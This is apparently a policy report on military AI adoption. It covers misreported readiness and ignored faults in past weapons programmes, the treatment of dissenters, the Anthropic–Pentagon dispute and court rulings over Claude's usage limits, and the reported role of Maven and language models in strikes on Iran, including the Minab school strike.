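Readiness figures in Marine aviation were often wrong even when no production decision was near. The DoD Inspector General cited an August 2001 Navy audit that found 9 of 15 Marine squadrons had overstated their readiness. The DoD Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) found errors in the rates of 5 of 6 Osprey squadrons. In a later audit of squadrons flying other aircraft, 9 of 10 commanders misreported readiness, according to Defense Daily. Many of these errors may have been honest mistakes. The Osprey case is good evidence that pressure can cause false reports, but careless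 reporting is probably more common.

Officials can also reclassify a fault as waived, which keeps it in the files but lets the programme move on without fixing it first. In August 2000, months before the false records, the inspector general found that the Marine Corps had waived 22 major deficiencies during the Osprey's tests. Some were "a severe hazard" to the aircraft or people, according to Nextgov's *DOD audit* (2000).

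One captain told Wong and Gerras about changing the recorded distance between a bomb and an injured lieutenant. The true distance might have forced the unit to evacuate the lieutenant during the handover to its replacements, and the captain feared that soldiers would die without a leader. The captain may have been right about the danger, but anyone who later used such reports to study brain injuries would have had false data.

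According to a colonel, American units similarly tended to rate partner forces as unready when the Americans arrived and ready when they left, so the ratings depended partly on the Americans' timetable. An official reviewing an AI project after six months might see the same pattern, because the project's managers have a reason to describe faults as serious at the start and minor at the end.

### Warnings that reach the top

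In February 2017 assessors watched the crew of the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* carry out navigation exercises. For most of the exercises, they noted by hand that the bridge had trouble communicating with other parts of the ship, but they left this pattern out of their summary. In June the *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship. Sailors in the destroyer's combat information centre, who were supposed to help the bridge track other vessels, had not noticed the container ship.

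All four ships in the U.S. Navy's 2017 accidents had valid navigation certificates. The Navy's reviewers found that assessors relied too heavily on checklists, and that a bridge crew could pass even if it worked badly with the combat information centre. A ship could face more than 200 inspections, certifications and visits in three years. Adding inspections did not help much when the summaries left out what the inspectors had seen.

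GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2017) found that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share two years earlier. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certifications in seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare.

When a certificate lapsed, the crew could keep sailing with a written plan to reduce the risk. The Navy had intended such plans to be rare. In nearly every plan, the stated reason for the lapse was a lack of training time, and the remedy was more training later. The Navy then cancelled 84 training events for the Japan-based ships because it needed the ships for operations. Many plans only recorded that the training had not happened, though an official who counted them might have thought that the fleet was managing its risks.

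Sailors on these ships thought that their captains could not say "no" to a mission. But warnings about the general problem had already reached Pentagon officials with the power to act. In a 2015 reply to GAO, quoted by The Maritime Executive, the Pentagon wrote that the Navy was "well aware of the risk" and had accepted it so that more ships would be available in the region.

Senior Navy leaders may have underestimated that danger, partly because the Navy's statistics were reassuring. The number of accidents had been falling slowly before 2017, and in a 2013 safety briefing the leaders heard that there was "no apparent correlation" between missed training and accidents. When the reviewers returned to the raw data, they found that basic mistakes in the analysis had produced misleading trends.

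These ships were under pressure from a constant demand for patrols, not from an adoption mandate. The Maritime Executive (2017) reported that the fleet had halved since 1989 while the proportion deployed had doubled, so about as many ships were at sea. Tired and poorly trained crews also made serious mistakes on the day of the crashes. The reviewers studied ships that had already crashed, which makes it easy to see every earlier lapse as a warning. But the demand for ships did take time away from training and assessment, and a technology deadline could do the same.

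The U.S. Navy cancelled all the risk plans in October 2017. It later explained that a ship now needs to notify a four-star fleet commander before it operates outside the rules. This makes it harder for exceptions to accumulate unnoticed, provided the commander does not approve them automatically.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence units shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The system had wrongly classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for many years, later wrote that operational tests had already revealed classification errors, but the Army had not dealt with them properly. He also blamed crews' training and their excessive trust in the automation, so a better response to the test results might not have prevented the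 shootdowns.

Known faults can stay unresolved for years even without schedule pressure, so removing a deadline would not automatically get them fixed. In December 2025, long after the Osprey entered service, GAO found that the officials responsible for the aircraft had closed 45 risk assessments but had not fully responded to 34 other known risks involving possible failures of airframe and engine parts, according to Defense One (2025).

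### When fewer reports look like progress

Suppose troops use an AI system 10,000 times a month and it makes an error in 2% of uses, or 200 times. In the first month, they report half of the errors, so officials receive 100 reports. Then a deadline approaches, everyone gets busier, and the share reported falls to 10%. Officials now receive 20 reports, so the system appears to make one-fifth as many errors, although its error rate is still 2%.

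| | Errors | Share reported | Reports received |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Under pressure | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| After real improvement and better reporting | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. If engineers halve the error rate and officials encourage users to report half of the errors again, the number of reports rises from 20 to 50. A manager ranked on the number of reports would look two and a half times worse, even though the system makes half as many errors and officials learn about more of them.

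In *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting*, Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) measured a gap of this kind in civilian work by comparing the official injury logs of 38 contractors at an American construction site with medical insurance claims. Contractors with a poor safety climate, as measured by a survey of their workers, left 81% of reportable injuries out of their logs, while those with a good climate left out 47%. If two such firms each had 100 reportable injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the other 53, making the first look almost three times safer.

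The study measured attitudes to safety, not schedule pressure, so it cannot show how much a deadline reduces reporting. Its method is still useful to armed forces because it checks reports against a record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

For AI, a force can create such a record by having experts check a random sample of answers. If they check 500 uses in the example above, they should find about ten errors, whether users report half of them or a tenth. If the system had really become five times better, they should find about two. Experts can check this many answers every month, and the sample is large enough to distinguish the two cases fairly reliably. This method works less well when an expert cannot tell whether an answer is right, and it would usually miss very rare faults.

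### How would anyone report an error by military AI?

A soldier knows at once when a rifle jams, but an AI system's fuel estimate that is a quarter too low looks just like a correct one. A sergeant relying on it may discover the mistake only when the convoy runs short, and may then blame the drivers or the road. If users notice only 40% of a system's errors, they can report at most 40%, however honest and conscientious they are.

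Language models can also give different answers to the same question. An engineer who repeats the sergeant's question may get the right figure and close the report because the fault has not come back. A useful report therefore needs the exact question, any documents the model used, its answer and the model version. Few people will copy all this out by hand when they are busy. A button could save it in seconds, although on a classified network the force might not be able to send the saved material to the supplier.

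The Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days, so the force may have replaced the model that made an error by the time an official reads the report. The official may be tempted to close the report as out of date, even though the new model may have the same fault. Testers could add each reported error to their regression tests to check whether the next model repeats it.

Public documents do not make clear whether the Pentagon has a single channel for reporting AI errors across the services. The ordinary channels do not suit AI very well. A wrong answer that someone catches in time does not usually count as a mishap, and a user of a commercial chatbot may not know which office should receive a deficiency report. Cybersecurity staff deal with break-ins rather than ordinary model errors. Without an obvious place to report an error, a user may mention it only to a colleague.

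Usage figures do not make up for missing error reports, because a wrong answer counts as a use just as a correct one does. Continuous monitoring could, but in 2025 some services and agencies did not know whether anyone would do it.

The Pentagon also lacked a routine way to collect what its staff learned from buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four at the Pentagon. Officials said they were not ready to share lessons from such purchases because Pentagon policy did not require anyone to collect them. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to change the policy.

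Such lessons mostly concern contracts, data rights and testing requirements, so collecting them would not create a system for reporting errors. It could still help offices avoid weak contracts. For example, an office that learned its contract did not oblige the supplier to investigate wrong answers could warn the next office before it signed. Outsiders will find it hard to check on progress because the Pentagon, unlike most federal agencies, does not have to publish a list of its AI uses, and the list that GAO's auditors used to choose the four purchases was classified.

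### Does wide use reveal faults sooner?

Supporters of rapid adoption can argue that under-reporting matters less when many people use a system. If a model has a fault that appears once in 5,000 uses, a test of 300 trials has only about a 6% chance of revealing it. If troops use the model 100,000 times a day, the fault appears about 20 times a day. Even if they report only 1% of these errors, the first report should arrive after about five days on average. A small group of careful testers might take months to find the same fault.

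This is a strong argument for low-risk tools such as search software. Fast updates could also improve reporting. Officers told Wong and Gerras that they took care over reports when they could see the purpose. A user whose complaint leads to a repair within a week has good reason to send another.

The argument is weaker for systems that can kill people. In the example, the fault has occurred about 100 times before the first report arrives, and officials may doubt the first few reports, as they did with the Mark 14 torpedo. A rare AI fault can look like a user's mistake, especially if engineers cannot reproduce it.

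An error that every user overlooks also goes unreported, however many users there are. If a model leaves the same caveat out of every intelligence summary, and readers never see the original reports, a million uses may produce no complaints. To find the omission, someone has to compare a sample of the summaries with the originals, and a project leader who is competing on speed has little reason to assign people to that work.

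## What happens to people who say a system is unreliable?

Dissent is easier to dispute than an error report because it is a judgement about what might go wrong, whereas the report describes something that already has. The risk of speaking up also depends on who does it. Reporting faults is part of a tester's job, but testers' superiors still control their budgets and often their next posts. An officer or engineer who objects outside that role may look obstructive. A supplier can go further and refuse to let an armed force use its product in ways the supplier considers unsafe, which the force may see as a threat.

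### The Bradley fighting vehicle

The Bradley carries infantry into battle alongside Abrams tanks. It has a 25-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles, but its aluminium armour is light, and the early models carried fuel and ammunition inside with the crew. According to GAO's *National Defense* (1980), the vehicle exceeded the Army's reliability goals, but the first vulnerability tests showed less protection than the Army required. The Army bought it anyway, and by early 1986 one division in Germany had 370 of them.

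Air Force Colonel James Burton monitored vulnerability tests for the under secretary for research and engineering. He wanted the Army to fire Soviet weapons from random angles at Bradleys loaded for combat, with their engines running. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred to test components one at a time, with carefully planned shots, and to calculate the rest with computer models.

Each side had a reasonable argument. Planned shots help engineers understand why a part fails, and the Army did not want to destroy expensive vehicles to confirm what it already knew. Random shots show what is likely to happen to a crew, but only if there are enough of them. If three out of ten random hits destroyed the vehicle, the true rate of destruction could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%. The main weakness of planned shots is that planners can avoid the places where a hit would do the most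 harm.

In the first phase of the tests, the Army fired 68 shots at vehicles and components, but only ten at a fully loaded Bradley. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (February 1986) concluded that this phase did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and found that the Army had set test conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. The official monitoring the tests had reported that the Army avoided catastrophic losses by aiming away from critical areas. He considered the ammunition inside the vehicle a major hazard, and warned that burning aluminium and fire-extinguisher gas might also hurt the crew.

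Burton and the Army's vice chief of staff, General Maxwell Thurman, testified to a House subcommittee in January 1986. Thurman said that the Defense Secretary's staff had helped write the test plan and approved it, and that GAO had watched the tests. He argued that random shots could not produce usable data, and that nobody needed to test shots that would obviously destroy the vehicle. But the Army's test report included no estimate of the casualties from such hits, so Congress could not get from it the information the Army said it already had.

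The two sides also interpreted the same shots differently. After one shot, the Pentagon's analyst counted five casualties and the Army counted three, partly because they disagreed about whether a soldier with a ruptured eardrum was a casualty. Thurman pointed out that a general sitting beside him had ruptured an eardrum in Vietnam and then won a medal in the same action.

The Army argued more broadly that armour is only one way to survive. It said a Bradley could use speed, cover and its own weapons to avoid being hit, and that without the Bradley the infantry could not keep up with the tanks. Another general compared it to the F-15 fighter, which is also very vulnerable when hit. Some people who wanted better tests agreed that the Army needed the vehicle. The Christian Science Monitor's April 1986 editorial *The Bradley vehicle's troubles* called for prompt, independent and realistic tests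 but opposed starting again with a new vehicle, because a replacement would take about ten years.

Burton worked on the Defense Secretary's staff, but the Air Force controlled his postings. In his 1993 memoir, *The Pentagon Wars*, he writes that the Air Force tried to send him to Alaska in 1984 and backed down after members of Congress objected. In 1986 it ordered him to Ohio, and he retired instead. The Pentagon's inspector general investigated and cleared the Air Force of impropriety. Representative Mel Levine and Senator David Pryor then made their own inquiry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), they concluded that Burton had been forced out for criticising the tests, called the inspector general's report "incomplete and misleading", and asked congressional committees to look into the case.

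Military officers move often, so an ordinary transfer and a punishment can look the same in personnel records. The timing and the earlier attempt to move Burton make retaliation plausible but do not prove it.

Burton had more success with the tests. The Army began a second phase in March 1986 but suspended it because of a disagreement with the Pentagon, according to a second GAO report titled *Bradley Vehicle* (1986), published that November. Late that year Congress passed the live-fire testing law, which makes casualties the main concern, as Burton wanted. It also requires testers to consider how easily an enemy can hit the vehicle and how well it fights, which were the Army's main points.

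Even with the law in place, GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) found that the Army planned too few shots with some likely enemy weapons to support statistical conclusions. The planned operational tests also left out helicopters and enemy forces made up mostly of armour.

GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990) lists the improvements the Army had made to the Bradley by 1990, including more armour, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, safer storage for fuel and ammunition, a modified fire-extinguishing system and a stronger engine. It is hard to know how many of these changes Burton caused. In April 1986 an Army spokesman told Tate (1986), a reporter for *Stars and Stripes*, that the tests had shown the vehicle was already good and that the planned changes were "marginal improvements". They would cost $65,000 to $75,000 per vehicle, or about 5% of its price. But the Army had known since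 1980 that the vehicle was poorly protected, and the storage changes dealt with the danger Burton had stressed. The dispute probably made the Army act sooner and do more.

Critics of Burton's memoir, including some who admire his courage, find it too simple. They blame many of the Bradley's problems on the Army's failure to decide, at the project's start in 1964, what such a vehicle was for. A 1998 television comedy based on the book exaggerated the story further. But GAO's auditors reached a conclusion similar to Burton's main criticism of the tests, so that criticism does not depend on his word.

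The Army had a reason to avoid bad news about the Bradley because it was already buying the vehicle in large numbers. An office that has to meet a deadline has a similar reason. However, no leader had set a deadline for the Bradley, so the case is weak evidence about the effects of mandates.

### Anthropic's limits on its AI model

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". That phrase could apply to a manager who delays a purchase over a trivial form or to a tester who has found a serious fault. The best-known conflict that followed was with a supplier.

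American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. In late 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its limits on use and accept a contract term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

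Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons mostly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. This is the same kind of dissent as Burton's, and realistic trials could in principle have shown who was right.

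The argument about surveillance was mainly about law and policy. Anthropic said that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law was not written to deal with them. No test of Claude could settle that. But Anthropic also warned that the model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and testers could check that claim. The company added that giving up the limits would contradict its values, and Amodei published an essay on the dangers of AI abuse by democratic governments. An official who heard these claims together could easily mistake the technical warning about data collection for a political argument.

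When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon and that others had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy products out of government systems, or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

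Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do business with Anthropic. In early March he formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

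The Pentagon's written reasons came mainly from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the board that can waive test rules. He argued that Anthropic might change or disable Claude during a military operation. He wrote that the company wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

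Part of this argument is strong. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and a limit that seems clear in a contract may be hard to interpret during a battle. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar case for the Pentagon, stressing the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses. The Pentagon could have dealt with that problem by buying from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

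The claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude was weaker. The company gave the court unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use, and tests that miss a hidden change in Claude would probably miss one in a rival's model too. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, but argued that it trusted Anthropic less.

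### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August. Lin found that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had wanted to make an example of the company. The order notes that on 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close", which suggests that Michael did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

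The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation defines a supply chain risk more broadly. The majority ruled that the definition covers a company that changes its product to deny some function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear such a change. They accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

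Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, gave another reason for the Pentagon's concern. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability was also one of Anthropic's reasons for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The two sides could therefore agree that the model was unpredictable and still dispute who should decide what to do about it.

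The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude despite the California ruling (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

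Anthropic called its own product unreliable, but it also refused to sell Claude without the limits and made claims about law and values. The Pentagon was therefore not simply punishing the company for a warning about reliability. A supplier that accepted the contract term and wrote in its technical documents that the model was not ready for autonomous weapons might have had no trouble. But that approach would leave the decision about using the model entirely to officials who are under pressure to move quickly.

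Other suppliers will probably become more careful about what they disclose. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what the government may treat as a risk. A company worried about this may still report a fault it can fix quickly, but it has more reason to keep quiet about a weakness that would rule out a profitable use.

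NSPM-11, the AI order that Trump signed in June 2026, gives suppliers another reason for caution. It directs agencies to end contracts with a company whose "pattern of conduct" is contrary to the order's requirements for suppliers. The word "pattern" suggests that a single objection should not be enough, but a company that objects every time someone proposes the same unsafe use could create a pattern. Agencies can waive the rule, which protects suppliers that are hard to replace more than it protects small companies with several competitors.

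### What do serving staff think?

The public record contains much less about dissent inside the armed forces. The clearest examples are complaints to GAO's auditors from DOT&E staff and an Air Force respondent, whose names were not made public. They described problems with oversight, but none identified a particular AI model as too unreliable to use.

Before the mandates, the Army officer Paul Lushenko surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval war colleges. He reported in 2023 that officers could support adopting AI weapons without really trusting them, which he called a "trust paradox". If that is common, an officer who carries out an AI order without complaint may still have doubts. The survey was about imagined systems, though, so it doesn't measure what staff think of the models they use now.

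Retired officers, who no longer need a promotion, have spoken more openly than people still in uniform. Clearinghouse's record of the Anthropic case lists a brief in which former service secretaries and retired senior officers support the company. Their support in a legal dispute does not show that they consider Claude unreliable, or that serving officers agree with them.

Resignations and complaints to inspectors general are poor measures too. Inspectors general keep most complaints confidential, so outsiders cannot count the ones about AI. People who resign often give no reason, and many people left DOT&E because the Pentagon had cut their posts.

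Silence could mean that staff are satisfied or that they are afraid. Suppose 5 of the 100 people in one office doubt a system, and all of them say so. In another office of 100, 50 people have doubts but only one in ten of them speaks up. Both offices produce five objections, but an anonymous survey would find about 5 doubters in the first and 50 in the second, as long as staff believed that nobody could trace their answers. The Pentagon could run such a survey every few months for much less than a field trial costs.

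### Protections for whistleblowers

Congress passed the main law protecting service members from reprisals in 1988, two years after Burton retired. Neither that law nor the separate ones for civilians and contractors' employees deals specifically with disputes about how well an AI model works.

| Who objects | Main protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Service member | Nobody may punish a lawful report to Congress or an inspector general | The department mostly investigates itself, and a bad posting can look routine |
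| Civilian employee | An outside agency can investigate, and an independent board can reverse a punishment | The law does not usually cover disagreement with a lawful policy decision |
| Contractor's employee | Can complain to an inspector general and later sue | The report must concern a serious matter, such as illegality, gross mismanagement or a specific danger to public safety |
| Supplier | None of these laws; only its contract, procurement rules and the Constitution | Lawsuits are slow, and the supplier may lose its business before they end |

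The gap in protection for civilian employees matters most under an order to adopt AI quickly. An employee who reports that an official skipped a test without the authority to waive it is exposing a broken rule, but if the Pentagon's waiver board lawfully drops the same test, the employee may only be disagreeing with a policy. The law still protects the report if the employee reasonably believes it shows gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, though that is hard to show when nobody has tested for the fault.

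A tester who finds a fault in a classified system can report it to an inspector general or a suitable congressional committee, but cannot legally give the details to a newspaper. Burton benefited from public attention that a critic of a classified AI system could not easily get.

In September 2025 Hegseth also criticised the complaints system, telling senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that inspectors general had become a weapon for bad performers and promising "no more anonymous complaints". His concern is partly reasonable, since a false complaint can hold up an officer's career for months. But a junior engineer who doubts a favoured AI project may not complain without anonymity.

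### When objections protect a service's own interests

Leaders have some historical reason to distrust dissent. Scholars of military innovation have documented many cases of parochial resistance, in which people oppose a change because it threatens their branch, budget or status. The historian Elting Morison describes such resistance, from about 1900, to a British method of naval gunnery that Lieutenant William Sims had reported on. Gunners using the method kept their sights on the target while the ship rolled, instead of waiting for the roll to bring the gun into line, and they hit far more often.

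The US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the existing guns and sights, tested the method on dry land and declared it impossible. On land the gunners had to move the whole weight of the gun themselves, whereas at sea a heavy gun tends to stay still while the ship moves beneath it, so the gunner has less work to do. Sims eventually wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who helped bring him home and put him in charge of target practice. Without Roosevelt's help, the bureau's objection might have delayed the method for years.

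In this case the people who called the new method unreliable were wrong, and they used a test to defend their position. An order to adopt it by a fixed date would have helped the Navy. The outsider who bypassed his superiors was right, so the case supports both mandates and the protection of dissenters.

An objector's motives are a poor guide to whether the objection is correct. Burton was an Air Force officer criticising an Army vehicle, and an Army general might have suspected rivalry between the services, but the Bradley's ammunition was still dangerous. Anthropic had commercial interests, including its reputation with customers and employees, but its refusal also put a great deal of money at risk. That suggests the company was sincere, though it could still have been wrong about what its model can do.

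Asking what result would change the objector's mind is more useful. Burton could name one, because a loaded Bradley would either protect its crew from a Soviet weapon or fail to. A similar trial could test Anthropic's claim about autonomous weapons, with an agreed error rate and realistic conditions. An objector who cannot name such a result may be protecting an interest, or may have a moral or legal objection that lawyers and elected officials should consider. The test conditions also need checking, since the Bureau of Ordnance chose a test that its rivals were bound to fail.

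Checking objections can be worthwhile even if most of them only protect somebody's interests. Suppose nine out of ten do, and the tenth identifies a real fault that would do 50 units of harm if ignored. If each check takes a week and the delay does 1 unit of harm, checking all ten does 10 units of harm and prevents 50. If each check took six months, the delays would do about 260 units of harm, and a leader would be right to refuse most of the checks. A shortage of testers slows checks, so it can make leaders less willing to investigate objections, even if nobody wants to punish the people who raise them.

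## What have recent military AI deployments shown?

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, 50 days after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI memorandum. The day before the war began, President Donald Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, so American forces began the war using a model they had been ordered to remove.

### Maven and language models in Iran

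US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven grew out of a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. It now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a user can pick a target, choose a weapon, order the strike and watch its effects in the same system. Maven can also search intelligence reports, summarise them and draft possible courses of action, which are tasks for a language model.

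Accounts of what the language models did in Iran differ. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps Maven and other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers. If Claude only ranks a list that people have compiled, its mistakes change the order of attack, but if it proposes sites, a mistake can add a new building to the list.

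The Pentagon also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The Pentagon's AI chief linked Grok to "2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets" within 96 hours, in a sworn statement quoted by IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. The Pentagon made the statement to help block a pollution lawsuit against xAI's data centres, so it had a reason to stress the model's importance. The figure does not show what Grok contributed to any particular strike.

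Some of the testing from before the war is public. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had practised with Maven in exercises since 2020. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported in 2024 that the corps could do with about 20 people what a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had done in Iraq in 2003. The exercises mainly showed that Maven saved time and staff, but Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Engineers have probably improved Maven's accuracy since.

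But those figures concern image recognition. Anthropic's court case revealed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before use. They have not published results for Claude and Maven working together, or for officers using both under pressure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in general terms in May that the office was testing its algorithms diligently.

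Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. This doesn't establish how often models err in Maven, because the benchmark tested models from 2025 or earlier that answered largely from memory, whereas Maven can give a model documents to work from.

In the second week of the war, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven move to Stanley's office by 8 April and become a programme of record, which gives it a more secure place in the budget (Defense One). Maven had already been in use for years, but the Pentagon made it permanent before anyone had finished investigating the war's worst known targeting error.

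### Why the number of targets says nothing about errors

By 5 March, American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). After 38 days the total was 13,000, or about 340 a day. Stanley called these "targets", while other accounts call them strikes. The counts can differ because one target may need several strikes.

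One thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer than that to check each one, because many of them work at the same time and planners had chosen some of the targets before the war. These factors also make the figure a poor measure of how much Maven sped up the work.

Accuracy is even harder to judge from the total. It would be 13,000 targets whether American forces attacked 13 wrong places (0.1%) or 650 (5%). To estimate the error rate, investigators would have to check a random sample of targets against what was really there. If they checked 500 and found five mistakes, the true rate would probably lie between 0.3% and 2.3%, or about 40 to 300 wrong targets in the whole campaign. They would also have to agree in advance whether an empty barracks or a decoy counts as a mistake.

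The Pentagon has published no such check, and outsiders cannot easily make one. The New York Times documented damage to 22 schools and 17 health facilities in Iran. According to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, Cooper accepted a possible American connection to only one of these 39 sites, the school in Minab. One in 13,000 is about 0.008%, and 39 in 13,000 is 0.3%. Neither figure is an error rate, because Israel was also bombing Iran, a blast aimed at a real military target can damage a clinic next door, and the list leaves out houses, shops and offices.

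The Pentagon did publish usage figures. Classified use of Maven rose 89% in the month of the campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily traffic, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), rose to about 45 times its earlier level. Stanley took this as a sign of the troops' "insatiable appetite" for AI. Usage figures like these do not measure how often the tools were right.

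According to a commentary in Defense One, armed forces have tried to produce targets faster than an enemy can respond since at least the Vietnam War. Hitting more targets does not bring victory closer unless somebody can explain how destroying them serves the aims of the war.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, and wounded at least 95 (Airwars (2026)). Iranian state media gave a higher death toll.

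The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance for the school (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). By the time of the attack there was also a playground, but American databases still listed the site as a military facility.

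Chennamkulath (2026), retelling a Bloomberg investigation in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, writes that some analysts had noticed the changes but nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. One reason may be that officials believed the site was a naval base. The New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had long paid more attention to Iran's missiles than to its navy, which Trump then made a top priority of the war. Analysts ran out of time to update every record before the strikes began.

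A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the attack was aimed at the school building. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The State Department replied that it gave the findings no credibility. American officials have said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with their strikes on the base.

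The Pentagon's investigation could be the best source on AI's role, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to delay its release until after the November elections. What outsiders know of it comes from unnamed people who told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the time needed to work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had reduced their role.

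| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | Strong, from news investigations, the UN mission and a leaked preliminary inquiry, though Washington has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The official record of the site was out of date | Strong, from satellite images and several officials |
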